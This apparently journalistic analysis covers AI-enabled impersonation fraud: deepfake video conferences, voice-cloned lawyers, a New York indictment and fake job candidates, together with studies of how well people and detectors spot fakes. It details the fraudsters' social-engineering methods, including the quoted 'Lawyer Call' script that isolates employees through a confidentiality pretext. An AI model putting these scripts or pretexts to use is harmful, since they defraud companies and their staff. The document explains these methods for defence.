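They concluded that the fraudsters had laid false speech over pre-recorded video and broadcast it through one main account. The single account is the best evidence for this, because in a real meeting each participant's voice comes through their own connection, as would the voices of several live impostors on separate computers. Poor lip movements are weaker evidence of a recording, because a live fake can also have them when its voice and picture take different amounts of time to process. The strange background is hard to attribute to a face swap, which changes only the face. It more likely came from software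 that generated the whole picture, or cut people out and placed them in front of a new background. Ordinary virtual backgrounds can also produce ragged edges, though they don't usually damage the Zoom logo.

The police say deepfake technology altered "some portions" of the conference. Some of the rest may have been real footage of officials speaking elsewhere, dubbed with new words. There is plenty of such footage of public figures.

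The format made the deception much easier, because a businessman expects to listen when heads of state and ministers give a briefing. Nobody would think it strange that the president of Singapore didn't chat with him, and he would probably hesitate to interrupt so many important people. The cleverest part was the acknowledgement at the end, which made a recording seem to respond to him. It needed no live technology, because the fraudsters knew he was coming and could prepare the line in advance. To reuse the conference on another victim, they might have needed to change only the introduction and the closing remarks.

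If he had asked the prime minister a question, the recording could not have responded. The fraudsters might have had an excuse, such as a full agenda or a bad connection, or an accomplice could have replied as a moderator. They could even have answered in a copied voice over the recorded picture, although the lips would not have matched. A live impostor could have replied at once, with a plausible face and voice, but would still have needed to know the answer. The technology doesn't supply private knowledge, such as what the real person said to the victim at their last meeting.

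The fraudsters waited until after the call to persuade the victim to pay. As in the March 2025 fraud, they used a fake lawyer, who contacted him separately. The victim sent at least S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million by the South China Morning Post's conversion) to a company's bank account in a series of transfers. He later felt that something was wrong and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May.

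A recording also has technical advantages for fraudsters. They can use the slow, high-quality face swap that takes 45 seconds per run, discard bad takes and choose the best angle. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* describes software that generates sound and picture together and closely reproduces a speaker's voice, including the acoustic quirks of the original recording. The software occasionally inserts words that aren't in the script, which could expose the fraud on a live call, but someone preparing a clip can generate it again.

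### Was video still behind in 2026?

In February 2026 Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies AI and cybersecurity, told The Guardian that voice cloning was already excellent but that deepfake video still lagged. TechCentral.ie also quotes him as saying of the models that "almost anyone can use them now". An outlook in Fortune (2025), published about six weeks earlier, also put cloned voices past an "indistinguishable threshold". But it rated video much more highly than Heiding did, describing stable faces without the flicker or the warping around the eyes and jaw seen in older deepfakes.

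The research on voices mostly supports both claims. Speech generated from text can sound more natural to listeners than a real recording, and live conversion takes a third of a second or less on ordinary hardware. But "indistinguishable" overstates the quality of live conversion. Listeners rated the best copies at about 4 out of 5 for similarity, and the converted speech contained a few more unintelligible words than the original. In Zheng and colleagues' English test, speech recognition software got 3.1% of the words wrong after conversion, against 2.0% before.

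Heiding was right about live video in February. Two months earlier, Li, Pun and colleagues had needed a data-centre processor to animate a portrait at 16 frames a second, probably with a lag of more than a second. The faster face swaps that could run on a home computer had the flaws that Fortune had said were gone. By October, Luo and colleagues had a steadier and more realistic swap running at 21 frames a second on a gaming card, and their examples include partly covered faces. The gap had narrowed, but a realistic face still came seconds too late for conversation, while a copied voice was fast enough.

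His comparison matters much less for recorded video, because delay is irrelevant and the makers can hide their failures. Heiding and Fortune may have had different kinds of video in mind. A fake also doesn't have to match the best research to deceive someone. The May conference, three months after Heiding spoke, had mismatched lips and a damaged logo, but it still convinced a businessman whom the fraudsters had prepared well.

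The research figures may not show how convincing these fakes would be at work. The researchers mostly tested good recordings under controlled conditions and chose which examples to show. They did not try to fool a suspicious colleague on a compressed video call. Criminals may also use older software than the papers describe, or commercial services that publish no measurements.

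## The same fraud at other companies

Fraudsters have used much the same method as in Singapore against the engineering firm Arup, the Italian private bank Fideuram and, according to prosecutors in New York, companies in the United States and Britain. One person poses as a senior executive and asks for help with a confidential deal, another poses as a lawyer and vouches for it, and the fraudsters give the victim a reason not to discuss it with colleagues. Not every case has all three parts. Public accounts of the Arup fraud mention no lawyer, and those of the Fideuram fraud mention urgency but no demand for secrecy.

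### Arup, Hong Kong, 2024

This is the Hong Kong case that some later writers seem to have mixed up with the Singapore one. Hong Kong police described it in February 2024 without naming the company, and in May Arup, a British firm that designs buildings and infrastructure, confirmed that it was the victim. (Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) wrongly calls it a financial institution.)

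According to the American law firm Fisher Phillips, a finance employee in Hong Kong received an urgent email, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret business deal. He suspected phishing and proceeded carefully. Then he joined a video call with the chief financial officer and several other executives. He stopped worrying because he recognised their faces, voices and even office backgrounds.

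He was right to suspect the email, and talking to the supposed sender was a sensible response. But he did this in a meeting the fraudsters had set up, so it could only confirm their story.

Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the executives beforehand and used AI to add false voices, which would explain why the offices looked right. The people on screen reportedly asked the employee to introduce himself but otherwise hardly interacted with him. They gave instructions, and the meeting ended abruptly. A similar use of recordings still worked more than two years later, in the fake conference with Singapore's prime minister in May 2026.

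After the call, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he asked the company's head office about the deal, roughly a week after the first contact. The finance director in Singapore became suspicious at the second request for money, whereas the Arup employee kept paying. It is unclear whether police have since arrested anyone or recovered any of the money.

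### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender, and manages about €450 billion. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent transfers so that the group would not miss a deal abroad. According to Il Post, the impersonator alluded to technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting directly, which gave a reason for its subsidiary to pay.

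Molesini then got a phone call from someone who sounded like the managing partner of the Italian branch of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm. Molesini knew the man and recognised his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), but the fraudsters had cloned it with AI. The real lawyer knew nothing about the fraud. The fraudsters then sent emails that looked like the firm's, with the names of foreign companies and the accounts to pay.

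Molesini knew the real speaker's voice, unlike the listeners in most tests of voice clones, and the clone still convinced him. He is only one listener, and the message from "Messina" had already prepared him for such a deal, but the case suggests that knowing someone's voice gives little protection against a voice clone on the phone.

The fraudsters deceived Fideuram's chairman, Molesini, who then told the finance department to make the payments. The chief financial officer carried them out. Calling Molesini on a known number would not have exposed the fraud, because he had given the order himself and would have confirmed it. In the Singapore and Hong Kong cases, the fraudsters targeted the employees who made the payments.

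The bank sent about €95 million in a series of transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong. The amount was large, but Il Post calls it normal for this type of transaction and well within Fideuram's means.

#### How much came back

The money had left before Fideuram's internal controls detected a problem. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the bank quickly detected irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. Nobody has said how long this took.

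A bank in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. Milan prosecutors, working with colleagues in Lisbon, found another €13 million in a Portuguese bank, and a judge ordered the money seized. These sums make up the roughly €53 million that Reuters reports as recovered. The €13 million may not have reached Fideuram yet, since a seizure secures money but doesn't return it.

About €36 million is still missing. The fraudsters moved it through a network of foreign accounts and converted it into cryptocurrency, which makes it much harder to trace. The €53 million and €36 million add up to €89 million, about €6 million short of the total. Rounding may account for some of the gap, because il Giornale gives the Chinese sum as "more than" €40 million and the missing sum as "at least" €36 million. None of the reports explains the rest. Headlines also differ on the size of the fraud because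 some count what left the bank and others count what is still missing.

#### The chairman and the investigation

Molesini resigned on 12 March 2026, citing personal reasons, and Fideuram gave no further explanation at the time. No report establishes that he left because of the fraud. According to Reuters, neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, and il Giornale reports that the bank does not appear to have taken action against him. Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national living outside Europe for suspected computer fraud.

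The case became public on 25 September, when the newspaper Corriere della Sera published a reconstruction that the other Italian accounts largely follow. Reuters spoke to two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. The outline is therefore fairly well supported, but no one has published a recording or a forensic finding on the cloned voice.

Il Giornale places the case in a series of Italian frauds, including losses of €18 million at the engineering group Maire Tecnimont and €5.5 million at the gambling company Sisal, and treats the cloned voice as a new step. But Reuters notes that fraudsters had used AI the year before to mimic an Italian government minister's voice and persuade the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million. The authorities later recovered the money.

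### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit with wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy. They accuse the three men of joining a conspiracy that used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and took more than US$129 million from companies around the world. The alleged fraud ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 1798.

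These are allegations, and the law presumes the men innocent. No denial appears to have become public. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and it was unclear whether Hazan had a lawyer, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Authorities arrested Soall in Spain on 17 June, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom on 7 September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The United States has requested their extradition.

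"Super intelligence" is the department's own term. The indictment refers simply to artificial intelligence, according to Brinsa's article *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, published on a blog about AI failures. The alleged method could have been carried out with the voice clones and fake faces already available in 2024.

#### How the fraud allegedly worked

The group typically targeted accounting staff who could approve a large transfer. The first message appeared to come from the chief executive. On 8 October 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank read one such email, which Brinsa quotes from the indictment: "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on." It came through an electronic signature service with a non-disclosure agreement attached, and named an outside lawyer to call about a "compliance" discussion later that day.

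*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) gives DocuSign as an example of the platforms involved. The choice of service was clever because a request sent this way really does come from a well-known company, no matter who initiated it, and office workers are used to signing what such services send them. At the New York bank, the agreement came with the first message, earlier than in Singapore.

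A phone or video call would follow, in which the caller used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The caller would then refer the employee to the lawyer, who eventually said where to wire the money.

The group generally used the names of real lawyers, often at one of the world's 50 largest firms. An employee who looked the lawyer up would have found a real person with a suitable job, but that would not have confirmed who was on the phone. Prosecutors say Soall mainly impersonated lawyers from the United Kingdom. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports that the conspirators also used AI to look and sound like the lawyers, though, as in Singapore, they may not always have needed to.

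Prosecutors list six losses, from about US$2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to about US$11.6 million at a financial technology company in the United Kingdom. The other four victims are hospital systems in Missouri and California, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts and a pet food company in Florida. The six losses add up to about US$31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total.

The Associated Press reports that the men allegedly targeted thousands of companies. The six losses average US$5.3 million, and at that average, US$129 million would mean about two dozen victims. Prosecutors may have picked out the larger losses, in which case there were more victims. Still, the great majority of attempts must have failed, unless many victims lost very little. Prosecutors do not appear to have said whether anyone recovered any money, and Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate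 CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) found nothing about recoveries in the department's announcement.

### The "Lawyer Call" script

Soall allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the script was meant to convince victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees.

In the passage Brinsa quotes, the lawyer begins by saying that confidentiality is "a greater priority" because the company the employer is supposedly buying is listed on a stock exchange, and mentions insider trading. This is effective because companies planning a real takeover of a listed company do limit who knows about it, and an employee who leaks the plan can get into serious trouble.

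At this point a careful employee might well ask whether anyone else at the company has signed a non-disclosure agreement, presumably to find out which colleagues they may talk to. The script has the lawyer reply that the chief executive had expected the question, and that the "answer is not yet".

The lawyer's answer rules out asking any colleague, because if nobody else has signed, the employee would break the agreement by talking to them. If the lawyer had named a colleague who knew about the deal, the employee could have asked that person about it in person. "Not yet" also makes the isolation sound temporary, as though the employee is just the first to sign and others will soon follow.

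The chief executive's supposed prediction also makes the employee's doubt seem normal and already dealt with, and it suggests that the lawyer and the chief executive have talked. The employee raises the doubt only with the fraudster, and Brinsa points out that even a quiet word with a neighbour would now feel like going around the boss.

The script is evidence of what someone planned to say, but prosecutors would need recordings or testimony from victims to establish what any particular employee heard.

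### Two banks, one month apart

The employee at the New York investment bank believed the story and authorised a transfer of about US$2.85 million, but the staff who process and check the bank's payments stopped it. A month later, prosecutors say, the Rhode Island bank lost US$2,684,580 to the same deception.

The fraudsters deceived their immediate target at both banks, and the sums were nearly the same. In New York the payment still had to get past people the fraudsters had not spoken to. These people had presumably signed no agreement, and no chief executive had asked them for a favour, so they had no reason to keep quiet about a payment that looked odd.

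According to Brinsa, the indictment mentions the back office in only half a sentence and doesn't explain its decision. The unfamiliar account, the size of the payment, a missing document or a call to the real chief executive may have prompted it. The controls at the Rhode Island bank aren't publicly known either. The bank may have lacked a second check, or someone may have made the check and let the payment through. The comparison shows that a company can stop the fraud after it has deceived the person with authority to pay, but not which control a company should copy.

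### What changes and what stays the same

The fraudsters used AI to imitate a group of executives at Arup, the lawyer at Fideuram and, allegedly, mostly the chief executive in the New York case. They seem to use it for people the victim would expect to recognise. Molesini knew the lawyer, so the fraudsters had to imitate the lawyer's voice, but they apparently needed only text to pose as "Messina". A finance department that watches for fake video of its own chief executive could miss a fraud like the one at Fideuram.

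The roles vary less. The executive provides the authority, and the lawyer provides the details, including the account number. Law firms routinely handle acquisition paperwork, so payment instructions from one look ordinary, and the executive never has to discuss bank details.

The deal is always large, urgent or secret, and usually foreign or connected with an acquisition. *The Rising Tide of AI-Enabled Social Engineering Scams* (2026), by the American law firm Skadden, lists other excuses for secrecy, including regulatory requirements, coming layoffs and an urgent ransom payment. A real company might hide any of these from most of its staff, so an employee can't dismiss a request just because it is confidential. They should worry when the secrecy prevents them from checking whether the request is real.

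Gen Digital's *Phantom Deal* describes a campaign of this kind that relied on forged non-disclosure agreements. The fraudsters discouraged their target from checking instructions with the legal, finance, treasury or compliance departments. The security company calls the agreement "the payload", meaning the part of an attack that does the damage. The term fits the Singapore fraud and the "Lawyer Call" script well, but it is a little strong, because an agreement moves no money by itself and Fideuram lost more than any other company here in a fraud with no reported agreement.

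In none of these cases does a published account credit the discovery to someone who noticed a flaw in the fake face or voice.

### Whether the cases are connected

No police force, prosecutor or news organisation appears to have linked the Arup fraud, the Fideuram fraud or the New York defendants to the Singapore case.

Some overlaps might tempt a reader to link these cases to the New York one. The finance director paid in March 2025, within the period the New York prosecutors allege. *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) lists Singapore, Portugal and China among the countries where accounts allegedly received the money, and Fideuram's money turned up in Portugal and China.

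None of this is good evidence of a common culprit. Singapore and China are large financial and commercial centres, and criminals of many kinds move money through them. Different groups can also use the same launderers. Hazan allegedly boasted of having laundered more than US$400 million in three years, over three times what prosecutors say this fraud took. If that was true, most of the money came from somewhere else. Other fraudsters could also have copied the method from the news, because the Arup case made headlines around the world a year before anyone contacted the finance director.

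In the table, the New York entries are allegations, and "not public" means that no published account gives the detail.

| | Arup, 2024 | Fideuram, 2026 | New York indictment, 2024–2026 | Singapore, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First contact** | Email to a finance employee | WhatsApp message to the chairman | Email to accounting staff, sometimes through an e-signature service | WhatsApp message to the finance director |
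| **Roles impersonated** | Chief financial officer and other executives | Parent company's chief executive; a lawyer he knew | Chief executive; lawyers at large firms | Chief financial officer, chief executive and others; a lawyer |
| **Medium of the AI imitation** | Group video call, probably recorded | Phone call | Phone or video call | Video call |
| **Pretext** | Secret business deal | Urgent deal abroad | Confidential transaction, such as an acquisition | Confidential restructuring |
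| **Sum sent** | About US$25.6 million | About €95 million | More than US$129 million in total | About US$499,000 |
| **Point of discovery** | Employee asked head office after 15 transfers | Internal controls noticed the transfers after the money had left | Back office stopped one payment of about US$2.85 million; otherwise not public | Second request for money, the day after the payment |

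## Judging whether the person on a video call is real

Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security noticed that his candidate's face looked fake, and he carried on with the interview anyway.

### The Evoke interview

After Rebholz advertised Evoke's vacancies on LinkedIn, a stranger messaged him to recommend somebody for the post of security researcher. IT Brew reports that parts of the stranger's story didn't fit together. He said the candidate was based overseas, but the CV put the candidate's last job in San Francisco. He had also posted that he was looking for work himself, yet he wasn't applying to Evoke, and explained that he had just taken another job. His profile picture was a cartoon character. (CybersecAsia's *Deepfake job applicant nearly fools AI‑security CEO in hiring interview* (2026), which summarises a report in The Register, says the cartoon was the candidate's picture.)

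The stranger introduced the candidate, who went by Kenta, in an email. He then made sure Rebholz had seen it, told him when Kenta answered, and pressed him to reply right away. Rebholz often gets referrals, but nobody had ever pushed him like this.

Kenta joined the Google Meet interview with his camera off and took 30 to 45 seconds to turn it on. Rebholz began to suspect a deepfake during that wait. A face swap needs less time than that to start, so Kenta may still have been setting up the software, though an honest candidate with camera trouble could easily take as long.

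When the video came on, Kenta's background was virtual and his face looked "very soft". According to CybersecAsia, his dimples appeared and disappeared as he moved, a typical fault of software that generates each frame separately, and his glasses reflected what looked like a green screen.

The conversation was odd too. Kenta took control of it by asking about the job. He repeated things Rebholz had said in public and echoed Rebholz's questions before answering them. Kenta laughed when asked to go through his career history, and Rebholz thought Kenta had realised he was under suspicion. Rebholz continued the call, but Kenta did not get the job.

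### Why Rebholz went on

Almost every warning sign had an innocent explanation. Strangers get in touch when a company advertises publicly, and Rebholz knew that many security professionals hide their faces online, so even the cartoon seemed normal. By the time he saw Kenta, he was 95% sure, by his own estimate, that he was talking to a deepfake, but he still worried about rejecting a real person who looked unusual on camera.

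This worry was reasonable, because a cheap webcam or a skin-smoothing filter can make anyone look artificial, and a false accusation would be insulting. But Rebholz could ask for more evidence without first deciding whether Kenta was real. He has since said that interviewers need to be willing to have an awkward conversation and challenge the candidate.

He had worked as a chief information security officer and researched deepfakes, so he didn't hesitate out of ignorance. An employer could make the request less awkward by giving every candidate the same check, so that asking for it doesn't imply suspicion of any one person.

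### What Kenta wanted

Kenta's aim is unknown, and no loss has come to light. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of iProov, which sells identity checks, told IT Brew that the encounter had the hallmarks of a scam. He thought it sounded like "a low-effort attempt" rather than North Koreans trying to place someone in a security company.

CybersecAsia says Rebholz later learned that Kenta was probably part of a North Korean network that uses fake IT workers to steal code and sends their salaries home to pay for weapons. It doesn't give the evidence for this.

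The method would suit such a network. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a live face swap lets one North Korean operative interview for the same job several times as different people and keeps the operative's real face off wanted notices. In Computer Weekly's *Meet the deepfake fraudster who applied to work at a deepfake specialist*, Sandra Joyce of Google describes one person who ran nine false identities and had them give references for each other. Kenta's pushy friend on LinkedIn could have been a false identity used in this way.

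Ordinary fraudsters could do all of this too, so the resemblance is weak evidence. Forrest may also be right about the effort but wrong about the culprit, because a network that applies to hundreds of companies doesn't need to prepare carefully for each one.

### Jake Moore's invented candidates

Kenta was a poor fake, but better ones can get further. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, applied for two jobs as people who didn't exist and received an offer for each, according to HCAMag's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real*.

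Moore built his first candidate, "Jack Morris", in a few hours. He had ChatGPT write a CV, used a free website to swap his face, and added a LinkedIn profile and a counterfeit passport. As Jack, he passed two rounds of interviews for a £38,000 sales job at a large IT company. A chief executive had given permission, probably the head of ESET, because neither employer ever learned of the deception.

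A colleague told Moore he would be more impressed if Moore could do it as a woman. Moore spent four months preparing "Jackie Morris", a fictional Asian woman with a new passport and an Instagram account that showed her on a beach with her husband and dog. This time he also changed his voice live, with a $50 tool. The job was a £30,000 marketing post with 262 applicants, and the company invited four to interview. Moore first got past an AI chatbot that screened candidates, then spoke to a human interviewer on video.

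During that interview, another program listened to the conversation and gave him bullet points whenever he didn't know an answer. Such help makes it harder to identify impostors by their pauses, a check that has caught others. When Pindrop interviewed "Ivan X", its software detected an unnatural pause after an unexpected technical question. A candidate with a fast enough prompting program doesn't have to pause for long, and many honest candidates pause to think.

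Moore's experiment shows that the method can work, but not how often. The account is his own, he has 22 years of experience in crime prevention and research, and HCAMag does not say whether he made other applications that failed. Neither interviewer seems to have suspected anything, so they had no reason to test whether his face was real.

### A departed employee's face

In *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes an impostor who had to resemble a real person, though perhaps not one the viewers knew well. The case concerns Telekom Malaysia's American subsidiary. These are allegations, and the law presumes the three accused managers innocent.

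An employee left the subsidiary in 2020. The managers allegedly did not record the departure and had the employee's salary paid into an account they controlled from August 2020 until May 2025. When they finally recorded the departure, the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview. The managers allegedly recruited somebody to pose as the employee. Human resources then asked for a video call, and the impostor used an AI program to look like the departed employee.

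The salary was one part of an alleged fraud of more than US$20 million, most of which did not require a deepfake. Prosecutors do not say whether anyone on the call noticed the fake face. Telekom Malaysia uncovered the scheme through an internal investigation and reported it in April 2026.

Asking for video was sensible and evidently made the fraud harder to sustain. But human resources apparently had to reach the former employee through the managers who were hiding the departure. Contacting the person at an address or phone number those managers did not control would have been a better test than looking more closely at the face.

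### Four checks and how they fail

Someone who doubts a face on a call can do several things, and the most reliable of them come before the call starts.

#### Confirm the person's identity before the call

Rebholz could see before the interview that the CV and the referrer's story gave different locations for Kenta. An employer can also contact a candidate's former workplace, using contact details from the workplace's own website rather than the CV.

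This catches invented careers but may miss those stolen from real people. The applicant who posed as the Tokyo executive Kenbun Yoshii used a CV that matched a real person, so a search would have confirmed that the person existed. Moore also found that forged documents and a few years of social media posts are getting easier to produce.

A meeting in person is much harder to fake. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that the applicant in the Tokyo case, who had asked for fully remote work, ended the interview on hearing that the job required attendance in person. Analysts found only afterwards signs that the video was probably synthetic, so the attendance rule prevented the hire without anyone having to judge the face. Moore also recommends meeting in person and, for distant candidates, suggests paying a firm in their own country to meet them and check their documents.

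Employers also need to check that the person who passed the interview is the one who starts work. Matt Moynahan, chief executive of the detection company GetReal Security, told Computer Weekly about a large company that didn't notice when its new hire looked visibly different from the person it had interviewed. Some job seekers pay a professional to do their interviews. The stand-in may use their own face, which would pass every test for a deepfake.

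#### Ask the person to remove the virtual background

Rebholz recommends this. A virtual background hides the room, and its ragged edges can disguise faults around a swapped face.

A real room is weak evidence that the face is real, because a face swap does not alter the surroundings. An impostor can therefore agree to turn off a virtual background. More capable software could also insert a false room before the video reaches the meeting program, and turning off the program's own background would not remove it. A refusal is only mildly suspicious, since many people would rather not show a stranger their bedroom.

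#### Ask for a hand across the face or an object in the frame

Picking up a mug on request shows that the video is not a recording, but it doesn't interfere with a live face swap unless the mug passes in front of the face. Asking the person to move a hand across their face is meant to disrupt the swap itself.

Interviewers have caught impostors by asking them to wave a hand in front of their face. In the best-known cases, the impostors wouldn't do it. In March 2025 Bettina Liporazzi, a recruiter at the digital studio Make, interviewed a supposed software engineer who claimed to have a broken camera, and she insisted on video. In Fortune's *A recruiter agreed to interview what seemed like a desperate job candidate* (2025), she says that the edges of the face were distorted and the mouth did not match the speech. When she asked the candidate to wave a hand, they left the call, having been on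 camera for about 30 seconds. According to Futurism, Dawid Moczadlo, co-founder of the security company Vidoc, ended a call after a candidate refused the same request.

Nobody in these cases saw how the hand would have affected the picture, so the impostors may have feared a test their software would have passed.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested the gestures. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36 and with someone else's face in 72, using two open-source face-swapping programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. In each session they sat still for two seconds, then performed a random series of gestures while a detector scored the video.

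The table gives the detector's results as an AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real person. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the person did | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sat still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
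| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Did two things at once, such as turning with the mouth covered | 0.932 | 0.867 |

FaceFusion was harder to detect when people covered their face with a hand than when they sat still. This is probably because the researchers had switched on a feature that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them out of the swap, so the hand looked normal. They didn't repeat the test with the feature off. With only six people, the study can't reliably rank the other gestures.

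The detector worked much better with several gestures together than with any one of them. Averaged over a whole series, its AUC was 0.988, compared with 0.878 for sitting still. An interviewer should therefore ask for a few different movements, including a turn of the head, and not treat one successful wave as proof that the person is real.

Firc and colleagues also measured how long people took to complete a gesture that the system accepted. The median was 3.1 seconds for real faces, 3.6 for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive. Software can measure such a difference, but an interviewer would hardly notice half a second, and a slow connection could easily cause the same delay.

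The study's full system wrongly accepted 2 of the 72 fake sessions (2.8%) and wrongly rejected 4 of the 36 genuine ones (11.1%). An employer who used it on every applicant would turn away or embarrass many honest people. The study measured a detector's performance, so an interviewer judging by eye may do better or worse.

#### Analyse a recording

Rebholz recorded part of the interview and sent it to Moveris, a detection company in Texas. An analyst can replay a recording slowly and look for faults a busy interviewer missed, but the answer comes after the call. That is usually soon enough in hiring, but an employee ordered to make an urgent payment needs other checks.

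The quality of the recording also limits the analysis. Recording a call may compress the picture a second time. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested detectors on fully synthetic videos at several levels of compression. On one set of videos, heavy compression cut the AUC of the best face-based detectors by 25 to 40 percentage points. On another set, the drop was much smaller.

Some companies now sell tools that analyze video calls as they happen. Daily Tribune's *iProov unveils deepfake detection tool* (2026) describes a product that shows the host a red, amber or green signal for participants. It checks, among other things, whether the video comes from a physical camera or from software posing as one. That check could catch a face swap, however realistic, at least until impostors learn to disguise the source. It could also flag honest people who route their video through software, for example to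 add effects.

### How well people detect fakes

People are better than chance at telling real videos and voices from fake ones, but not reliably enough to depend on. Three studies published in 2026 give error rates for both fake and real material.

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 1,901 students 70 ten-second videos of strangers talking. Half the videos were fake, and about half the students watched with the sound off. The researchers also had 2,203 students judge photographs of faces. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports a smaller video study. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed an online game in which 1,768 people judged voice clips from 138 speech systems and from real speakers.

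| Study | Material | People | Fakes taken for real | Real taken for fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Still faces | 2,203 | 69% | 33% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Videos | 1,901 | 50% | 25% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Videos | 195 | 28% | 21% |
| Müller and Choong | Voices | 1,768 | 29% | 36% |

The students were practically guessing about the photographs. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review, similarly found that untrained people in many earlier studies performed near chance at spotting high-quality fake faces. A matching profile picture is therefore poor evidence that a candidate exists.

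Movement seems to help, but Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used videos from a collection published in 2020, and current fakes are better. Confidence is not a good guide. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people misjudged more of the fakes than of the real videos but were equally confident about both.

The voice study found that people mistake real speech for fake more often than they did in 2021. Players of a similar game that year recognised 72.9% of the fakes, nearly the same as in 2026, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% in 2021 to 64.1% in 2026. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of everything. An interviewer who has just read about deepfakes may likewise be more likely to doubt an honest candidate than to catch an impostor.

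Players also did worse against the best voice software than the average suggests, spotting only 61.3% of the clips from commercial services, which are easy for criminals to obtain. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested a judgment closer to the one an employee faces, and found that listeners thought a cloned voice belonged to the same person as the real one about 80% of the time.

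People may be better at detecting a clone of a voice they know. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises this possibility because its listeners heard only strangers' voices, and people remember the voices of partners and friends very well. A clone of a lawyer's voice did fool Fideuram's chairman, but a business contact's voice is probably less familiar than a partner's or friend's.

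#### Whether training helps

Training has had mixed results. The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) reports success in teaching people to spot artificial faces. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not improve the accuracy of their answers.

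Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after every clip, scored 67.0% in their first five rounds. Those who played more than 15 rounds reached 71.0%, and the improvement stopped after about 20 rounds. Some of this gain may come from weaker players quitting.

Seeing an example can still help. Liporazzi had seen a similar fake on LinkedIn shortly before her interview, and said she might not have noticed the one in her interview otherwise. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, because the next version of the software may not have the same fault.

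None of these experiments reproduces a live call. The participants knew that some of the material was fake and could give it their full attention, whereas an interviewer expects a real person and has to keep a conversation going. But an interviewer can also ask the candidate to do something, which isn't possible with a video clip.

### How well software detects fakes

Detection software can do far better than people on material like its training data, and far worse on anything else. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested ready-made detectors on the same material the students had judged. The best photograph detector was right 97% of the time. The best video detector was right 49% of the time, because it flagged 86% of the real videos as fake, along with 83% of the fake ones.

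The researchers avoided detectors trained on that collection of videos. Such detectors would probably have done better, but a company that buys a detector can't choose which software an impostor will use.

Tests on deepfakes that people have circulated are also discouraging. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a 2024 collection from social media on which open-source detectors lost about half their AUC, enough to reduce even a near-perfect detector to guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy on it. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the results on this collection were much lower than the sellers' marketing claims.

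A company can set a detector to catch more fakes, but the detector will then flag more real people. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve detectors of fake images, and only five did better than chance on modern ones. Once adjusted to modern fakes, those five flagged between 39% and 63% of genuine smartphone photos. The test used still images, so the figures don't carry over to video calls, but a seller's claim about how many fakes its product catches is of little use without its false alarm rate.

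Voice detectors look more accurate in tests. The one Müller and Choong ran alongside their players was right 94.5% of the time. But it was their own detector, and they warn that such programs often fail on unfamiliar speech systems. Moore says he eventually fooled every detection tool he tried.

Detectors also produce false alarms on real calls. When Pindrop demonstrated its detector to Computer Weekly in a three-way Zoom meeting, the software correctly recognised the reporter as human but flagged Pindrop's public relations representative. The software was still in testing.

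### What Moveris's 95% means

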